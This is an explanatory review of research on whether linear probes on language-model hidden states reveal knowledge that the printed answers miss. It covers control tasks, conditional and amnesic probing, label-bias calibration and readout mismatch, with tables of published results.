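Improving a model's answers may take far less than full fine-tuning. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe scored 89.8% on kinds of argument it had not seen in training.

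The model normally answers "YES" if that word's logit is higher than the logit for "NO". Villuri and colleagues instead required the difference to exceed a single threshold, which they fitted on other kinds of argument. This raised the model's accuracy to 81.0%, closing 31 points of its 40-point gap with the probe. Setting the threshold at the median difference, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid, worked equally well. With four worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 81.4%.

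The table compares the models' answers with and without the threshold. It also gives the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, for the logit difference and the probe.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, % correct | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Answer with fitted threshold, % correct | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUROC of the logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

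The probe's lead in AUROC falls from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence is strongest for their own task, which is synthetic and has only two possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues' probe still outperformed P(True), which also compares the logits of two answers, though without a fitted threshold. A threshold would not have closed that gap, because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

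Even in the larger models, the hidden state holds some information beyond the greedy answer. The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 questions wrong, and the probe was right on 63% of these. The probe's overall accuracy was only 1.8 points higher than the model's (95.0% against 93.2%), because the probe also got some questions wrong that the model got right.

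## Does an accurate probe show that the model knew the answer?

An accurate probe does not by itself show that the model knew the answer. The probe learns from labelled examples, so it may compute the answer from other information in the hidden state. This may have happened when probes compared numbers in different notations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Researchers now use several controls to distinguish these possibilities, and each rules out a different explanation for a probe's accuracy.

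### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe twice, once on a real task and once on a meaningless one. The real task was to tag each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the meaningless task, which they call a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

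selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network could have scored well on the real tags just by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag. The linear probe was less able to do this, though scoring 71% on random tags still takes a lot of memorisation.

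Selectivity also depends on the hidden states. A linear probe scored slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word, which helps with both tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this dependence on the hidden states as an objection to control tasks. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. The hidden states encode which word they belong to, so a high score on random tags does not come from the probe alone.

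A control task works only if the randomly labeled items recur in the test data, as words do. Most multiple-choice questions occur only once, so a random label on a training question gives a probe no information about any test question, and every probe will score at chance. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used random labels to check probes that predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers on a version of MMLU, and the random-label probe stayed at chance. A probe that computed the answers itself would also fail with random labels, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the real probes read out information instead of doing extra computation. Here, random labels mainly rule out mistakes in the evaluation, such as testing a probe on its own training questions.

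A shuffled-label control is more useful when it preserves a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead it to a correct answer when inserted into a prompt. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, they shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between states and labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so they must have used more than position.

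### Information or ease of extraction?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between finding information in a hidden state and learning the task. They argue that the two are the same when the aim is to estimate how much information the state holds about a label, and that a more accurate probe then always gives a better estimate, however complex it is. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language.

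Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by their argument, hidden states hold no more information about the label than the text itself, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model. They conclude that people who prefer simple probes really care how easily the information can be extracted, and that the field should define that ease more rigorously. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes judging probes on accuracy and complexity together, because it is easy to score well on either one alone.

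In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) start from the same fact and conclude that mutual information is the wrong quantity to estimate. They instead use Xu and colleagues' usable information, which is better suited to comparing a probe with a linear output layer. But Pimentel and colleagues' point still applies. A linear probe shows that the answer is easy to extract with the help of labels, but the model may never have extracted it.

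### Untrained networks and input-only classifiers

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its hidden states still carry information about the input. If a probe does as well on this network as on the trained one, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything the model learned. Hewitt and Liang combined ELMo's basic word vectors with an untrained network, and their probe scored 96.3% on the real part-of-speech tags, less than a point below its score on ELMo's first layer.

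An input-only classifier doesn't use the network at all. Choo and colleagues' word-count classifiers, for example, accounted for most of the probe's lead over the model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least 10 points.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can be misleading if they get different questions right. Suppose there are 100 two-option questions. The wording reveals the answer to 80 of them, and the hidden state reveals the answer only to the other 20. If each classifier guesses on the rest, one trained on the wording scores 90 and a probe on the hidden state scores 60. The difference is −30, which could be read as showing that the state adds nothing, yet a classifier that used both would score 100.

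Conditional probing measures this added value directly. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline B joined to the hidden state h, and another on B joined to a vector of zeros:

gain = performance([B; h]) − performance([B; 0])

In the example, the gain is 100 − 90 = 10. ELMo's first layer had 0.04 bits more usable information about part-of-speech tags than the second under plain subtraction, but only 0.02 bits more when the probe also received the basic word vectors. Most of the information the second layer had lost was already available from the word itself.

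The gain depends on how well the baseline classifier can use its input. If B is a list of raw numbers and both probes are linear, any useful non-linear combination of those numbers in the hidden state counts toward the gain, even one that a small decision tree could find.

### Shortcuts that survive a new test set

Testing a probe on a new dataset checks whether it relies on shortcuts that exist only in its training data. Park and colleagues' probes mostly transferred poorly in such tests. Good transfer would be encouraging, but the probe could still be using a shortcut that both datasets share.

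Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones. Linear probes distinguished the two copies' hidden states almost perfectly on TruthfulQA. Their AUROC changed by less than 0.007 on MMLU in four models, but fell to near chance on paraphrases of the original questions. Zolfaghari also found that fine-tuning left a trace in the hidden states regardless of the training data. This trace was largely separable from the difference between correct and incorrect training, but a probe could succeed on any dataset by detecting the trace rather than anything about honesty.

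Sometimes the label and the shortcut are identical. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three tests, meant to represent three kinds of reasoning:

- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which applies rules
- ARC-Challenge for induction, which generalises from cases
- αNLI for abduction, which looks for the best explanation

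A linear probe at layer 32 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But all the examples of each kind came from a single test, so the probe could have recognised the test from its format or vocabulary. αNLI, for example, has two options per question, while the other tests have four.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the hidden states that was predictable from the source test, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that task format entirely explains the separation.

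This conclusion is too strong, because the procedure itself causes the fall. Removing the effect of the source makes the average hidden state nearly the same for all three tests. Since the source and the kind of reasoning are the same label, this also removes any average difference due to reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only the effects of the number of options and the response length for future work. They found that the probe could still separate the two four-option tests almost perfectly, so the number of options is not the only cue. The experiment shows that perfect accuracy is no evidence of separate reasoning modes in this design, but it can't show that such modes are absent. A better design would use several kinds of reasoning in the same format and from the same source.

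A probe that predicts the correct letter within one test avoids this problem, because all the letters occur in the same test. Its shortcuts are more likely to come from the wording of the options, as on TruthfulQA.

### Geometric relations in eight models

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) combined most of these controls. They used sketches from computer-aided design, written as lists of shapes with their numerical parameters. Designers can constrain pairs of shapes, for example by requiring a line to stay tangent to a circle. Liang and colleagues removed the constraints from the text and tested whether probes and models could recover them.

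The relation task had eight labels: coincident, parallel, perpendicular, tangent, equal, midpoint, concentric and no constraint. For each pair of shapes, the linear probe's input was the average hidden state over each shape's tokens. The model's own answer was the label whose first token scored highest after a prompt that ended just before the constraint's name. The probe and the model were tested on the same 2,000 pairs.

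The scores are macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for all labels. A label's F1 combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it gives that label) and recall (what share of the label's true cases the classifier finds).

| Model | Probe | Model's answer | Model's answer, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.683 | 0.095 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.699 | 0.072 | 0.142 |
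| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.709 | 0.257 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.725 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.265 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.716 | 0.129 | 0.239 |

Mistral answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. A model that always gives the same one of eight equally common labels has a precision of 1/8 and a recall of 1 for that label. Its F1 is 0.22 for that label and zero for the other seven, which averages to 0.028. Mistral's score therefore reflects a fixed preference for one label and is weak evidence of how well it understands geometry.

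Liang and colleagues corrected for such preferences by measuring how much each model favoured each label in ten prompts without any geometry. This calibration improved every model's score, but the probes still led by at least 0.345. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 0.089 to only 0.138.

The probe had other advantages, however. It was trained on tens of thousands of labelled pairs, from which it could learn the dataset's conventions. For example, two lines that happen to be parallel are labelled "no constraint" if the designer never constrained them to be. The probe also read the shapes' tokens at a middle layer, while the model answered from the end of the prompt. Information about the relation may never have reached the answer position, so the gap between the probe and the model is not evidence that the output layer fails to use information in the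 final hidden state.

The controls show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on the model's training. The second task in the table was to tell whether a whole sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints.

| Classifier | Relation | Whole-sketch status |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Small neural network, on the raw numbers | 0.560 | 0.612 |
| Boosted decision trees, on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
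| Linear probe, untrained language models | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, trained language models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Probes for whole-sketch status scored only 0.041 to 0.051 higher on trained language models than on models with random weights, so a score above 0.7 is weak evidence that the models understand constraints.

On relations, trained models scored 0.174 to 0.220 higher than untrained ones. Shuffling the order in which the sketch lists its shapes lowered the trained models' scores by 0.107 to 0.129, so part of the gain came from that order. The trained models still scored 0.059 to 0.100 higher than untrained models given the original order.

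The decision trees matched the probes on relations without any language model. A classifier can therefore learn to compute the relation from the numbers, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model had computed it. For Llama, a linear classifier scored 0.372 on the raw numbers, 0.531 on the untrained network and 0.717 on the trained one. Pretraining therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement over the raw numbers. It made the geometry much easier for a linear classifier to use, but the probe may still have learned the final step from geometric features to the label "tangent".

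A test with little training data gives stronger evidence that the models contributed to the probes' accuracy. With 400 labelled pairs, linear probes on three of the models scored 0.611 to 0.627, while decision trees scored at most 0.484. The hidden states evidently contain features that let a classifier learn the relations from few examples.

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on the same 400 pairs used to train the probe. The scores for the models' own answers rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, above the probe's score in every case. As with the number comparisons, this does not show whether the models already had the relations before fine-tuning.

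### Readable, used and known

An answer is readable from the hidden state if a probe can predict it on new questions. To attribute this to the model's training, the probe must also outperform the same probe on an untrained network and a good classifier that sees only the input. For the geometric relations, the probe clearly outperforms the one on an untrained network, but it outperforms the input-only classifier only when labels are scarce.

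A probe can find information that isn't useful to the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense in other sentences with about 83% accuracy, the same as after training on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, since it fell to 63% when the networks started from random vectors.

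To show that a model uses the information a probe finds, an experimenter has to change that information and observe the model's answer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this in BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe, removed the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until no linear probe could do much better than always guessing the most common label. Before the removal, probes identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy and the starts of phrases with 85%. Removing parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing as many random directions cut it only to 90%. Removing phrase starts made no difference. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the layer they changed.

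Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested individual features behind a truth probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. On statements not used to choose the features, the figures were closer, at 12%, 8.5% and 1%. The comparison also favoured the shared features, because they were selected partly for their influence on the answer.

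Liang and colleagues' interventions do not establish that the models use the geometric relations. In one test, they added noise to the input vectors of one shape and kept the cases where this changed the probe's prediction. Putting back the shape's original hidden states at layer 4 restored the original prediction in 75–84% of these cases. This shows that the probe depends on those states, but Liang and colleagues did not measure the effect on the model's own answer.

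A steering test measured whether the model uses the relation. The test added the average difference between the states for "no constraint" and "parallel" to both shapes. At the highest strength, at most 7% of answers changed to "parallel", and random directions had about the same effect. This is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the relation, because the model might represent it in a way that a single shared direction can't capture.

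Whether a model knows an answer depends partly on how we define knowing. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge, a probe can be enough if it beats the model's output scores, but Calderon and colleagues require the model itself to answer correctly. Their stricter definition is closer to what we usually mean by knowing, and the evidence for it has to come from the model's behaviour. The model should give the right answer across different wordings and formats, without first being trained on labels for that task.

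Under this test, the prompt can include a few examples if they only explain what the labels mean, but hundreds of training examples may teach the task itself.

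## Where between the hidden state and the printed answer is information lost?

Information about the answer can be lost at two steps after the final hidden state. The output layer may not turn it into the right option logits. A scoring method that adds up probabilities over a whole answer string can then choose a worse answer than the logits would. Yan and colleagues measured both losses on the same logic puzzles. On reworded versions of the puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy at each step.

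### Following an answer through its stages

The puzzles use made-up words, so general knowledge is no help. One says that Ivo is a marn, that every marn is a pavo, every pavo a joto and every joto bright. It mixes in some irrelevant rules and asks whether Ivo is bright. The answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", and each label is correct for a third of the puzzles. The prompt ends with an opening answer tag. From that point Yan and colleagues took four readings:

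- A linear probe reads the hidden state at the end of the tag.
- The label logits come from the output layer at the same position.
- The first-token score is the log-probability of a label's first token.
- The full-string score adds the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens, including a closing tag.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Puzzles | Probe | Label logits | First token | Full string |
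|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | familiar | 97.2 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | longer | 82.1 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | reworded | 83.0 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B Base | familiar | 97.5 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B Base | longer | 85.3 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B Base | reworded | 87.3 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | reworded | 77.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 33.3 |
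| Qwen3.5-4B Base | reworded | 75.1 | 34.7 | 34.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | reworded | 66.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Familiar puzzles, like those used to train the probe, need one or two steps of deduction, and longer ones need three to five. The reworded set keeps the same made-up words and changes only the sentence patterns, for example by writing that all marn things are pavo things, though Yan and colleagues call this set "lexical".

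The probe's results on the reworded puzzles are the best evidence about it. A classifier that saw only which words a puzzle contained scored 64.0% on the familiar set and 38.1% on the reworded one. Surface patterns may therefore explain part of the probe's 97.2% on the familiar set, but they explain much less of its 83.0% on the reworded set. Probes trained on random labels scored near chance, at 30.4% to 34.1%, which mainly rules out mistakes in the evaluation.

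*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers about causes, uses a stricter control. It counts an answer as encoded only if the probe's answer also flips when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction.

The first-token score nearly equals the label logits because softmax preserves their order, so the fall to 33.3% must come from the later tokens. By full-string score, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of the 1,000 reworded puzzles, so the later tokens must favour "unknown" strongly enough to outweigh the first token almost every time.

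Label length does not cause the collapse in accuracy. Dividing each score by the number of tokens changed nothing, and accuracy stayed at chance when single letters replaced the three labels. The complete collapse depends partly on the format. A version with lettered options reached 49.6%, and over 20 variants of prompt and labels, full-string accuracy averaged 38.3% and reached 56.3% at best.

The 33.3% figure also depends on scoring whole strings. Greedy decoding chooses the first token without considering later ones, so if a greedy reply begins with one of the three labels, it begins with the one that has the highest logit. The 33.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would print the right label, and the 57% from the label logits is probably closer.

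The base checkpoints lose accuracy at the same two steps, so the loss can't originate in instruction tuning. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a preference for "unknown" and that later training amplifies it. In the 9B model, that preference had little room to increase, since the base version already chose "unknown" for 97.2% of the reworded puzzles. In the 4B model, the accuracy of the label logits rose from 34.7% to 56.1% after post-training, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

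### A correction with two constants

Yan and colleagues tested how much of the loss comes from a fixed preference for one label. They added a constant to each label's full-string score:

corrected score of label y = s_y(x) + c_y

where s_y(x) is the original score for puzzle x, and c_y is the same for every puzzle. Adding the same number to all three labels changes no choice, so one constant can be zero and only two need fitting.

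To fit them, Yan and colleagues used 1,000 familiar puzzles without their answers. They searched for the constants that minimise

Σ (q_y − π_y)²

summed over the labels. Here q_y is the share of puzzles for which the corrected rule picks label y, and π_y is the share for which y is assumed to be correct, in this case one third.

In one reworded puzzle the correct answer is "true", and the correction works as follows:

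| | "true" | "unknown" | "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-string score | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Constant added | 3.25 | 0 | 1.55 |
| Total | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

"Unknown" originally leads "true" by 2.40. The constant gives "true" 3.25 more, so it finishes 0.85 ahead.

On the reworded puzzles, the correction raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%. It fixed 371 wrong answers but made 102 right ones wrong. On ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems in ordinary English, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%.

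Fitting two constants can't teach a model to solve puzzles, because the constants contain no information about any particular puzzle. They only change how large a lead "unknown" needs to be chosen. If the original scores did not vary with the correct answer, the corrected answers would be no more accurate than the same answers shuffled at random across the puzzles. Yan and colleagues compared the two on three newly generated sets of reworded puzzles. The corrected answers were right 58.5% of the time, about 25 points more often than the shuffled ones. Fitting the constants on only 25 unlabelled puzzles still gave an average accuracy of 58.0%.

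However, the assumed balance gives the corrected rule information that the model could not get from a single prompt, which is that "unknown" is right only a third of the time. The assumption was correct for all of Yan and colleagues' test sets. In the worst case they tried, a small error in it reduced the gain from 26.9 to 24.2 points. A large error could do much more damage. If "unknown" were correct for 90% of the puzzles and the rule chose it for only a third, accuracy could not exceed about 43%, while always answering "unknown" would score 90%.

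The corrected score of 60.2% is still well below the probe's 83.0%. The correction raises the full-string score to roughly the level of the uncorrected label logits (57.4% in the table of stages). This suggests that it mainly makes up for the loss from the later tokens, and that most of the difference between the probe and the output layer remains.

Some of that difference reflects supervision, since the probe was trained on labelled puzzles and the correction was not. In a separate test of training size, a probe on the 9B model scored 73.2% with 100 labelled puzzles and 92.9% with 2,000. The constants also balanced the labels on familiar puzzles but transferred imperfectly to reworded ones, where the rule gave a single label 46.2% of the time.

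Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent reasoning failures hide intact internal logic. Their correction supports a narrower claim, that in some models, string scores that look useless still partly track the correct answer. On ProofWriter, the correction raised OLMo 2 1B from 36.2% to 56.6% and Llama 3.1 8B from 33.3% to 47.7%, but it did not help Pythia 12B, which went from 34.3% to 33.5%.

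### Label bias and competing wordings

The additive correction builds on work with GPT-3. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that changing the order of four worked examples in a prompt could move GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews from 54% to 93%. They traced this instability to the model's bias towards answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining text. In a balanced test with 14 topics, for instance, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

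The usual result was a shift in the output probabilities that left much of their ordering intact. With one prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive when the threshold for a positive answer was a 50% probability. Raising the threshold to 68% brought its accuracy to 94%.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift without labels by replacing the review with an empty placeholder such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave this placeholder a 61.8% chance of being positive. They then divided each answer's probability by the probability of that answer for the placeholder, which is the same as subtracting a constant from its logarithm. This moves the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%. The method doesn't assume how often each answer is correct, but it does assume that an empty input should favour no answer.

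String scores can also mislead because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is equally sensible but not among the options. That leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so a common word such as "puddle" can score higher.

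To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues subtracted each option's log-probability after a short neutral prompt without the question. For the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy from 73.5% to 63.3%, so the correction can also remove useful information.

Yan and colleagues name competing wordings as one possible reason their recovery is partial. A model might give some probability to "True" or "yes" instead of "true". If that amount differs from puzzle to puzzle, no single constant can correct for it.

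In open-ended factual questions, a general preference for common words explains few errors. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compared the logit of the correct answer's first token with that of its strongest rival. They split each logit into two parts:

w · h = w · h̄ + w · (h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average final hidden state over all questions, so the first part is the same for every question and the second varies. In eight models, the fixed part favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures and was higher for more frequent tokens. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with frequency from the hidden state, the correct token won in only 1.7–5.4% of failures. Removing a random component of the same size recovered 0.5–2.1%.

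Raising the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers put that token first in at least 83% of failures, but the complete answer was then correct in only 30–38% of them. This edit uses the right answer, so it is not a practical remedy.

### When a constant cannot help

A label bias and a direction mismatch can produce the same wrong answers. In a question with two options, A and B, the model's answer depends on d, the logit of A minus the logit of B. With a label bias, d might be −1 whenever A is correct and −3 whenever B is correct. The model then always answers B, but adding 2 to the logit of A makes every answer right. With a direction mismatch, d might always be −2, while the correct option depends on an entry of the hidden state to which the unembedding rows for A and B give equal weight. A probe can read that entry, but adding a constant to a logit can't make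 every answer right, because the entry doesn't affect d.

The differences between four option logits depend on only three directions in the hidden state, which the output layer's rows determine. Any part of the state at right angles to all three does not affect which option has the highest logit.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, used this fact to divide the probe–output gap into two parts. Their models listened to a recording and chose whether the speaker was happy, sad, angry or neutral. Peng and Nuchged trained one linear classifier on the differences between the option logits and another on the full final hidden state, both at the answer position:

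gap = (logit classifier − model) + (state classifier − logit classifier)

where each term is an accuracy. The first part is what a better rule could gain from the same logits, and the second is what only the full state provides. The table gives results in percent for CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech. Neither classifier had heard the test speakers in training.

| Model | Model's answer | Logit classifier | State classifier |
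|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 |

A better rule on the logits would close most of the gap for Qwen2-Audio but less than a fifth of it for Phi-4-MM. The first part averaged 9.7 points and the second 18.1 across these five models and two collections of recordings. The second part may be somewhat inflated, because a classifier on thousands of entries can learn more about the recordings from its labels than one on three numbers.

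In Chételat and colleagues' tests of Llama 3 70B, by contrast, a classifier on the option logits never gained more than 1.4 points, so a correctable bias played almost no part.

Peng and Nuchged also tried a label-free correction that, like Yan and colleagues' correction, assumes each answer is equally common. It improved the printed answers in all ten cases, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, and recovered between 27% and 87% of the first part. They suggest that recovering the rest requires different scaling for each option or a boundary that varies between recordings, which a fixed constant can't provide.

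To test whether the models use the information outside the three directions, the researchers paired recordings in which the same speaker says the same words with different emotions. At an intermediate layer, they copied part of one recording's hidden state into the other's. Copying the part aligned with the option rows changed the answer more often than copying random directions did, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. Copying the four most informative directions outside the option rows changed it more often than copying random ones by at most 2.1 points. The models may still use emotional information that is spread over more directions, but the probe's success mostly depends on information that has little influence on their answers.

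### Swapping output layers between checkpoints

A direction mismatch can arise during pretraining because the output layer is learning at the same time as the rest of the model. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this in Pythia, a family of base models with saved checkpoints from the whole of pretraining. They took the final hidden state from one checkpoint and decoded it with the output layer from another:

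logits = W⁽ˢ⁾ h⁽ᵗ⁾

where h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the state at training step t and W⁽ˢ⁾ is the output matrix at step s. The state stays fixed, so any change in the answer comes from the output layer.

One task was to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". At training step 512 of 143,000, a linear probe on Pythia 6.9B identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy. The model's own output layer ranked the right verb higher 50% of the time, which is chance, and the best output layer from another intermediate checkpoint did no better. By step 2,000, the model's own accuracy was 100%.

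The 50% score could come from a direction mismatch or from a fixed preference for "is", since half of the phrases need "are". Adding a constant could correct such a preference. Swapping in another checkpoint's output layer does not distinguish the two explanations, because that layer may have the same preference.

In Pythia 1B at step 1,000, replacing the output layer with the one from the end of training raised accuracy on this task from 80.0% to 92.5%. The coordinates of the hidden state can drift during training, so He and colleagues repeated the swap after rotating the final output matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible. Accuracy then fell to 56.6%. The improvement therefore depends on how the two checkpoints' coordinates line up, so it is weak evidence that the earlier output layer was simply behind in its training.

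Swapping output layers between checkpoints gave steadier results for ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 output layer lowered the prediction loss of step-512 states by 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), with improvements in every language. It lowered the loss of step-256 states by 1.50 nats on average, but raised it by 0.73 nats in English, which made up only 2.3% of the predictions. From step 1,000 onwards, the best output layer was usually the model's own or that of a neighbouring checkpoint.

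A training experiment by He and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the speed of the output layer matters. They trained small models that differed only in the output layer's learning rate, and compared how well a probe and the model's own output predicted how common the next token would be. The early gap between the two was smaller when the output layer learned faster. It closed by step 2,048 at the lowest learning rate and by step 1,024 at the higher ones. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another, so a slow output layer delayed improvement in the model's answers but did little lasting harm.

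Some gaps remain at the end of pretraining. In phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", the verb that follows must agree with "author". The final Pythia 6.9B preferred the correct verb in 75% of cases, while a probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural in 100%. Output layers from other intermediate checkpoints reached at most 79%, so a temporary lag probably does not explain the gap. The gap was larger when the model had to compare two numbers, at 37 points for saying which was greater and 55 points for saying which was smaller. But a probe on the untrained network already scored 86% on both of these tasks, so the gaps do not show that training had taught the model to compare numbers.

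## Does instruction tuning widen the gap?

Instruction tuning does not consistently widen the gap. Across matched pairs of base and tuned models, the gap grew on some tasks and shrank on others, and in one study it moved in opposite directions for different models on the same questions. No published study seems to have trained probes on the final hidden states of both a base model and its tuned version on a test such as MMLU, which would be the most direct comparison.

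### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should answer the same questions, and the probe should read the position from which the model answers. The experimenter also has to report both accuracies, because

change in gap = change in probe accuracy − change in the model's accuracy

If tuning lowers the accuracy of a model's answers from 70% to 65% and that of its probe from 80% to 72%, the gap narrows from 10 points to 7, even though the tuned model is worse on both measures.

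Each model also needs its own probe. Tuning can change the direction in which a hidden state encodes an answer, and a frozen probe, trained before tuning, would then score lower even if the answer were just as readable. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed OLMo models through post-training and found that accuracy changed differently for a frozen probe than for a refitted one.

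Probes trained on a base model can work about as well on its instruction-tuned version as probes trained on that version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of true and false statements and tested them on a sixth. On the instruction-tuned model, probes trained on that model scored an average of 92.7% across six test sets, and probes trained on the base model scored 93.2%.

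In the last layer of Gemma 3 4B, a probe built from the tuned model's hidden states did much worse on the base model than one built from the base model's own. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of requests that call for the same software tool, then assigned each new request to the tool with the most similar average. On the base model's states, this found the right tool 57% of the time with the base model's averages and 31% with the tuned model's, compared with 20% by chance.

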